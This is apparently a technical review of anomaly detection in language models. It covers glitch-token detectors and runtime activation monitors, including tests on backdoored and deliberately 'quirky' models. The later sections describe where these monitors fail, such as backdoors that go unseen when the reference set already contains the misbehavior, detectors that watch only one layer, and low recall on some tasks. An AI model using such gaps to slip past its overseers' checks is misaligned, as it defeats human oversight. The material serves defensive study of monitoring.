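Land and Bartolo used the traces of training to detect anomalous tokens in 24 models. They first decoded each token to text and encoded the text again. They set aside any token that did not come back the same, because ordinary text could never produce it. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, because a prompt can't easily include them.

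They then ranked the remaining tokens. For untied models they used the length of the input vector and ranked the shortest as the most suspicious. For tied models they averaged the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference r. A token's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its output vector and r, so a score near 0 means that the vector points in nearly the same direction as r.

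Finally, they took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and, for each one, gave the model repetitive prompts that should lead it to output that token. They counted a token as confirmed as anomalous if its probability stayed below 1% on all of these prompts.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1% |
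| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

The 2% cutoff saves time but can miss anomalous tokens. Running the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data, confirmed 191 anomalous tokens, of which 175 (92%) were among the top 993 and so within the cutoff. The indicators also tracked how often each token appeared in OLMo's training data, even for common tokens.

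The cutoff probably worked less well for Qwen1.5. With 83% of the candidates confirmed, there were likely many more just below the line.

The indicators are most reliable for finding tokens that were rare in the model's training data. The prompt test can give a different result for harmless reasons. Some tokens mark the beginning of a text and occur only as input, so a model can be well trained on them and still never output them. Other tokens pass the strict 1% test but cause errors in ordinary use.

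The method needs access to the weights, but its results can carry over to closed models with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found anomalous tokens in open models that shared a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the same tokens.

### Searching by clusters

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GlitchHunter, which relies on the observation that glitch tokens often have similar embeddings. The method does not depend on those embeddings having small norms or being close to the centroid.

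GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbors, with stronger links between closer pairs. The Leiden algorithm then divides this network into tightly linked groups. GlitchHunter prompts the model with a random 5% of each group, keeps the groups where the sample contains glitch tokens, and builds a new network from the kept tokens. It repeats these steps until the set of kept tokens stops shrinking.

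Li and colleagues asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labeled it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. On eight open models, GlitchHunter had an average precision of 99.4% and an average recall of 63.2%, so nearly all the tokens it returned were glitch tokens, but it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens. It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for prompting the model with every token in the vocabulary.

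They also tested the idea from GPT-2 and GPT-J by running k-means and flagging the cluster nearest to the center of the table. This method had an average precision of 30.1% and a recall of 24.4%. Random selection had a precision of 3.2%, so glitch tokens are more concentrated near the center than in the table overall, but most tokens there are normal.

### Classifying tokens by activations

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked at the activations a token causes instead of its embedding. They found that glitch tokens produced unusual attention patterns and neuron activity. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B chat model, the differences were greatest from layer 19 on.

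The program labels a random 10% of the vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. It records the attention patterns and neuron activity for these tokens, reduces them to 75 numbers per token with principal component analysis, and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier then sorts the other 90% of the vocabulary. The program prompts the model to repeat each token the classifier flags, and discards the flag if the model succeeds.

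On five open models, GlitchProber had an average recall of 64.5% and took 89 minutes on average, compared with 26.5% and 473 minutes for GlitchHunter. GlitchProber's precision was 100% because its last step keeps only tokens that fail the repetition task, which is also how the study defines a glitch token. This figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the classifier by itself. The abstract reports an average F1 score of 0.86, which is hard to explain because these averages for precision and recall allow at most 0.78.

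GlitchHunter's recall was 63% in its own paper and 26.5% here. The two papers tested different sets of models and defined glitch tokens differently, so part of the gap may come from the labels. Activations can also be used to compute anomaly scores for whole inputs, but these scores raise separate problems.

### Searching for uncertainty

GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction uncertain, as *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains in its review of detectors. The measure is entropy:

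H = −[p(1) ln p(1) + p(2) ln p(2) + …]

If a model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives each of the four 25%, the entropy is 1.39. A model asked to repeat a familiar token should produce a distribution close to the first.

The gradient of the entropy shows which small change to a token's embedding would make the prediction more uncertain. Only the vectors in the table belong to real tokens, so the search has to move between table entries instead of following the gradient exactly. The search doesn't require glitch tokens to form a cluster or lie in a particular place.

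Searching for high-entropy predictions can miss some glitch tokens. If a model answers "Deity" with 99% probability when asked to repeat " Dragonbound", its prediction is wrong but has low entropy. A normal token can also give high entropy if the prompt is ambiguous.

An unusual region of the table does not always contain glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* found prominent clusters of ethically concerning words in the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It attributes the clusters to these words occurring too often in the training data, whereas glitch tokens usually occur too rarely.

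### Counts for recent models

Newer models still have anomalous tokens, though the apparent size of the problem depends on the test. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran repetition, spelling and counting tasks on every vocabulary token of ten models, including several released in 2026.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed repetition | Failed any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
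| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

These figures are far above the 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed, mainly because the definition used here also counts ordinary mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a long word that may have been common in training. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but fails on 28% fewer tokens, which suggests that general ability accounts for part of the count.

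Tang and colleagues reply that every model passed the counting task for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so the failures are largely specific to certain tokens. But some strings are harder to count than others, and tokens that failed only the counting task made up 15 to 29% of the total, depending on the model.

Llama 2 7B shows how much the test matters. Two of the three studies below used its chat version.

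| Study | Test | Glitch tokens out of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% on all prompts, top 2% only | 20 |
| Li and colleagues | Fails repetition, spelling or counting, with worked examples in the prompt | About 2,300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fails one repetition prompt, without examples | 6,425 |

The second figure follows from GlitchHunter's recall and the number of tokens it found. A recall of 64% therefore means little unless the reader knows the definition it is based on.

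The evidence for closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested only open-weight models.

### Irregular neighborhoods

Another approach tests whether the embedding table is smooth around a token. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Many methods assume that embeddings lie on or near a manifold, so that a small step along it changes the meaning only slightly.

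*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson et al., 2025) tests this assumption for each token by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r of it. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat d-dimensional space, the count grows in proportion to r raised to the power d. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by 4 in a plane and by 8 in three-dimensional space. A graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is then a straight line with slope d.

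Suppose a token is on a thin thread attached to a large sheet. When r is small, the count grows in proportion to r, so the slope is 1. Once r is large enough to reach the sheet, the count grows faster and the slope rises toward 2, so no single dimension describes the token's neighborhood.

The test's null hypothesis is somewhat looser than requiring a manifold, because it allows different behavior at small and large distances. Robinson and colleagues rejected it for many tokens in several open models. A rejection is evidence that a token's neighborhood is irregular, but a failure to reject is inconclusive.

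They argue that a model will probably respond less consistently to prompts that contain such tokens. But irregular neighborhoods and glitches may not coincide. A common word with several meanings could have an irregular neighborhood, and an unused token might have a regular one among other unused tokens.

### Asking for the meaning of a point between tokens

A researcher can also give a model a vector that belongs to no token. In experiments posted on a forum, Watkins put such vectors into a prompt that asked GPT-J for a definition. GPT-J usually wrote what read like a definition, and the themes changed with the vector's distance from the centroid. This could suggest that the space between tokens has layers of meaning.

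Layer normalization is a simpler explanation. Before an activation enters a layer, this step subtracts the average of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The layer's input therefore depends mostly on the activation's direction, not its length.

One can get points at different distances by starting at the centroid c and moving k units along a direction d. If c = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), the point is (1, k). Its angle from c is 6 degrees when k is 0.1, 45 degrees when k is 1, 84 degrees when k is 10 and 89 degrees when k is 100. The angle changes quickly at moderate distances and hardly at all beyond that. Definitions could therefore fall into bands by distance even if a vector's length had no effect on the model.

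The same normalization step may help explain why an unused token is disruptive. The token's input vector is often very short, but normalization scales it up to the usual size before it enters the first layer. The layer then processes what is left of a random starting vector as it would any other word's embedding. The effect is only partial, because the unscaled vector stays in the residual stream and later layers add to it.

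These experiments also show that a fluent definition is poor evidence that a model has learned a token, since GPT-J could define points in the embedding space that correspond to no token. Asking the model to repeat the token is a better test because the correct answer is known.

### Why a flag needs a prompt

Glitch tokens in the strict sense are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags normal ones. Suppose a detector catches all 133 "truly weird" tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and wrongly flags 1% of the other 50,124. It raises 501 false alarms, so only 21% of the 634 tokens it flags are glitch tokens.

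The random-direction test on GPT-J gave results close to this example. It flagged 425 tokens that were not on the list of 133, a false-alarm rate of 0.85%, and only 17% of its flags were on the list. Land and Bartolo's ranking for OLMo had a similar success rate, with the prompt test confirming 175 of its 993 candidates, or about 18%.

Prompting the model to repeat each flagged token removes most false alarms because it tests the behavior directly. If this test wrongly fails 1% of normal tokens, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, about 5 of the 501 false alarms remain. Real glitch tokens then make up 96% of the remaining flagged tokens, up from 21%. The errors may be related, however, because a long string in a rare script can have an unusual embedding and also be hard to copy.

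A prompt test needs comparison strings, because a model can also fail on ordinary words. Rumbelow and Watkins used 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings, and GPT-2 small failed to copy 18 of the words. One failure by that model is therefore weak evidence that a token is anomalous. The researcher should also read the failed outputs. In Li and colleagues' data, GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word counted as a glitch, although the model had evidently recognized the word.

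The most specific check is to give the model the same string split into different tokens. If it can then repeat the string, the fault is in the token, not the spelling. Tang and colleagues used this as a repair method, choosing the best of up to eight splits for each token. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tasks. Undoing only the last merge fixed about 40% in the three models where they tried it, so a token may still be at fault even if the model fails on one alternative split.

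Each model needs its own test, even if it shares a tokenizer with a model already tested. Li and colleagues found that the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. A token that no detector flags may still be a glitch token, since GlitchHunter and GlitchProber each missed more than a third of the glitch tokens in their own evaluations.

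## Finding anomalous activations while the model runs

A researcher can search the embedding table once, before anyone uses the model. Activations differ for every input, so a check on them has to run alongside the model and test whether each new activation is unusual. That requires knowing what normal activations look like, and some of their properties could easily be mistaken for faults.

### Oddities that are normal

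Activations are anisotropic, like the vectors of the embedding models used in association tests. They crowd into a narrow cone, which pushes their cosine similarities toward 1. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured this anisotropy in 21 models by averaging the cosine similarity of random pairs of activations. The average was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. Centering removes the part that activations share by subtracting the average activation from each one.

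Centering may not be enough if a few entries vary much more than the rest. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) defines an outlier dimension as an entry with at least five times the average variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest such dimension accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, an equal share would be about 0.02%.

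*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) proposed subtracting each entry's mean and then dividing by its standard deviation. If three entries have means of 0, 0 and 50 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10, this leaves the first two unchanged, while the third has 50 subtracted and is then divided by 10.

| Treatment | First activation | Second activation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1, 60) | (−1, 1, 60) | 0.999 |
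| Subtract the means | (1, −1, 10) | (−1, 1, 10) | 0.96 |
| Also divide by the standard deviations | (1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | −0.33 |

The two activations have opposite values in the first two entries, but this barely affects their cosine similarity until the third entry is put on the same scale as the first two.

A direction isn't important just because it has high variance. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, two principal components held 98% of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. At such layers, the probes did no better than chance on the leading components but were 96 to 99% accurate on the rest. The most anisotropic models in the study were also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages, so anisotropy isn't a defect either.

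Some tokens also have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few entries of their activation vectors. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early layers in Llama and Qwen models add these values, which stay in the residual stream until a late layer adds their negatives.

The first token almost always has massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map whatever the prompt, pushing the token toward a direction that the next step amplifies. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so at this position their absence is more unusual than their presence. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed in training, similar to the tokens that glitch-token detectors look for.

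Massive activations keep nearly the same ratios from token to token, so the cosine between any two tokens that have them is close to 1. Scaling to length 1 doesn't help, because (2000, 3, 4) becomes roughly (1, 0.0015, 0.002) and the other entries almost vanish. It's better to leave these tokens out, or to compare them only with tokens at the same position. Sofroniew and colleagues' procedure averages from the 50th token onward, which avoids the first token, but periods and newlines can have massive activations too.

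Their size also depends on the model's design. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, an extra normalization step lowered the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without making the model worse at predicting text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that one newer design cuts the largest values by half and another cuts them by 60%. A fixed limit on activation size would therefore not work across models.

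### Distance from a reference set

The usual method compares new activations with those from a trusted reference set, a collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, records the activations there, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each entry and how much each pair of entries varies together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation h is

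D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

If the entries are uncorrelated, this is the same as dividing each entry's difference from the mean by that entry's standard deviation, then taking the length of the resulting vector. For example, suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.5.

| New activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 10 = 0.3 |
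| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 / 0.5 = 6 |

A shift of 3 is unremarkable along the first axis and extreme along the second.

Because the distance uses the covariance, it is also larger for unusual combinations of values. Suppose two entries each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. The activation (1, 1) then has a distance of 1.03, and (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47. A diagonal version, which uses only the standard deviations, gives 1.41 for both.

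The diagonal version is popular because the full matrix is hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, the full matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With two hundred reference activations, most directions have no measured variance, so the matrix has no inverse. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a small constant to every variance to make the matrix invertible.

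Whether a distance of 6 is extreme depends on the model. If an ordinary activation has 4,096 uncorrelated entries, each is typically about one standard deviation from its mean, so the total distance is about √4,096 = 64. Moving a single entry to six standard deviations raises the total only to about 64.3. Ordinary distances already vary by about 0.7 if the activations follow a normal distribution, so a large fault in one direction could go unnoticed.

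Real activations may not follow the assumed normal distribution. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that differences in vector length violated this assumption in image models, and that scaling every vector to length 1 improved detection across 44 models. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that averaging the distances at several layers gives a better signal than using only the last layer.

### Comparing an activation with its neighbors

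Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as a single cluster. If half of the reference activations are near −10 and half are near 10, a new activation at 0 is at the mean, so its distance is zero, even though no trusted input produced an activation close to it.

The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, uses only the nearest reference activations. In a simplified form, the density around a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbors, and the score is

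local outlier factor = (average density around the neighbors) / (density around the new activation)

Suppose the neighbors are typically 0.1 apart and the new activation is 1 away from them. The neighbors' density is 10 and the activation's is 1, so the score is 10. In a sparser region where the neighbors are 2 apart, an activation 2 away from them scores 1, which is normal. The full method also smooths very short distances so that near-duplicates don't produce extreme densities.

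### Setting a threshold

A researcher who accepts false alarms on 10% of normal inputs can set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the trusted scores. Each trusted input should be scored by a detector fitted without it, because otherwise the scores are too low.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector this way from 200 clean examples. At the last token of the prompt, they take the difference h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ) between successive layers and compute its diagonal Mahalanobis distance from the clean examples, which gives one score per layer. A second Mahalanobis distance combines these scores, accounting for their correlations, and the model declines to answer if the result exceeds the threshold.

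The detector was tested on models with backdoors, which are behaviors planted in training and meant to appear only when the input contains a trigger. The tests covered four models, with results averaged over 14 backdoored versions of each. The average share of triggered inputs that the detector missed ranged from 0.7% for Gemma 2 9B to 9.4% for Llama 3 8B. On two versions, it missed about 77%. Both misbehaved even on inputs without the trigger, so the reference set contained the misbehavior and the detector treated it as normal.

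The detector also caught every text instruction hidden in an email or a coding question, but in Llama 3 8B it caught only 43% of the code instructions hidden in coding questions. Backdoors usually produced the strongest signals in later layers, and attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules produced them in early layers, so a detector that watches only one layer could miss a whole class of problems.

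The false alarm rate in the backdoor tests averaged 12 to 16%, above the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clean examples. Another possible cause is that the threshold was slightly too low, because they left each example out when refitting the final step but apparently not when computing the means and standard deviations in the first step.

As with glitch tokens, most alarms are false when faults are rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are faulty, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even if the detector meets its target of flagging only 10% of normal inputs.

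### The test on "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where a model reaches its output through an unusual internal process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents it as an alternative to fully reverse-engineering the model, since a detector only has to detect unusual processing, which other methods can then explain.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, created a test by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions in two ways. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and followed a faulty rule when it contained a name from the other, such as "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment, science and other subjects, with a separate model for each dataset.

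An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognizing "Alice". Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. With this change, detection in Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock.

The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. Every Bob-like prompt counted as anomalous, even when the faulty rule gave the right answer. The table shows the average AUROC across tasks for detectors fitted using only the trusted set.

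| What the detector used | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effect of each attention head on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Estimated effect of each attention head on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number never active on trusted inputs | not reported | 0.74 |
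| Probe for common misconceptions | Probe reading | 0.64 | not reported |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | Size of the change | 0.51 | not reported |

A method that also used the unlabeled test inputs averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. It suits developers who review inputs afterward, but not those who must catch a fault the first time it occurs.

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the local outlier factor's AUROC on activations, combined across layers. An asterisk marks cases where the model had not properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

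| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.58* |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.57* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.56* |

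Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on several other tasks. The two distance measures mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and their scores had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on attention heads were less correlated with these. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the head-based local outlier factor scored 0.96 for Mistral, while the activation-based version was at chance. Simply joining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the average score.

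Johnston and colleagues state that they excluded the combinations where a model had not learned the quirk, but Llama's average of 0.76 matches the mean over all ten tasks in the table. On the five tasks that both models learned, Mistral still averages higher, at 0.93 to Llama's 0.80, but nearly two-thirds of that gap comes from the city populations task. This is little evidence that more capable models are harder to monitor, and the researchers leave that question open.

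Mistral had barely learned any faulty behavior on modular addition, so the detector that scored 1.00 there was probably responding to some other difference between the prompts, such as the kind of name. Averaged over all tasks, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations also separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better when the correct and faulty answers agreed (0.83) than when they differed (0.79), so an alarm in this test did not specifically indicate a wrong answer.

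The science task shows how a change in ordinary inputs can mislead a detector. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the trusted questions but "false" for more than 99% of the test questions. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.37 for Llama, so it tended to rank normal prompts as more anomalous than quirky ones. The city population task had a similar imbalance, yet detection in Mistral was almost perfect, so the imbalance alone can't explain Llama's low score.

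A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen from trusted inputs will work on test inputs. Suppose trusted inputs score from 1 to 3, normal test inputs from 5 to 6, and quirky ones from 8 to 9. The AUROC on the test set is a perfect 1.0, but a threshold of 3, the highest trusted score, would flag every normal test input.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means the input's activations differ from those of the reference set. The cause may be a fault, but it may also be a new topic, a longer document or another language. Min and colleagues found that a reference set of general instructions did not work for emails or coding questions, although these are ordinary uses of a chat model.

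In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector raised false alarms on 98.4% of harmless Swahili inputs. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the reference set lowered the rate to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as much misbehavior overall. The results of Holmström and colleagues suggest why the initial rate was so high. If language is encoded along directions with little variance, the detector divides by their small standard deviations, which makes a change of language look extreme.

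The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it, but an overall false-alarm rate can hide a serious disparity, and neither Johnston and colleagues nor Min and colleagues report rates for separate dialects or groups of speakers. Suppose 95% of users have a false-alarm rate of 8%, and the other 5%, who write in a dialect missing from the reference set, have a rate of 60%. The overall rate is 10.6%, close to a 10% target, even though the detector flags most of what the smaller group writes. To find the disparity, a developer would have to measure the rate for each group separately.

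The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing is anomalous. In the benchmark that included Swahili, even the best detectors caught very few cases in some datasets, including one in which models wrote insecure code.

### Checking whether a probe is within its range

The same calculation can flag text unlike the data used to train an emotion or demographic probe. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for a classifier that labels requests safe or unsafe. It stores the average activation for each label and a covariance matrix shared by both. It then measures a new input's distance to each average and flags the input if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. For an emotion probe, one could store an average activation for each emotion, taken from the same layer and token positions the probe uses.

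Suppose a probe reads sadness from the first entry of a two-entry activation. Sad training stories average (2, 0) and calm ones average (−2, 0). Within each group, the standard deviation is 1 for the first entry and 0.5 for the second. A clause from a contract has the activation (2, 5). Its sadness reading is 2, the same as a typical sad story's, but it is 5 / 0.5 = 10 standard deviations from the nearest average. The program could withhold the reading or display it with a note that the text is outside the probe's training range. For a user-attribute probe trained on role-played chats, new activations would be compared with those from the chats, and many real conversations might fall outside that range.

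A probe's reading can be wrong even when the text passes this check. For example, a probe that has learned a stereotype may misclassify someone who asks for miso soup recipes for a friend, and the check may miss the error because the person writes much like the simulated users in the probe's training data. Text that fails the check may still be read correctly if its activations are unusual only in directions that the probe ignores.

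*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) offers a more direct test of whether a probe will work on new data. It compares the probe's direction with one fitted to the new data, using a version of cosine similarity that accounts for covariance. This comparison is a much less reliable predictor for difference-of-means probes, the type used for most of the emotion vectors. It also requires labeled examples from the new data, which could be used to measure the probe's accuracy directly.
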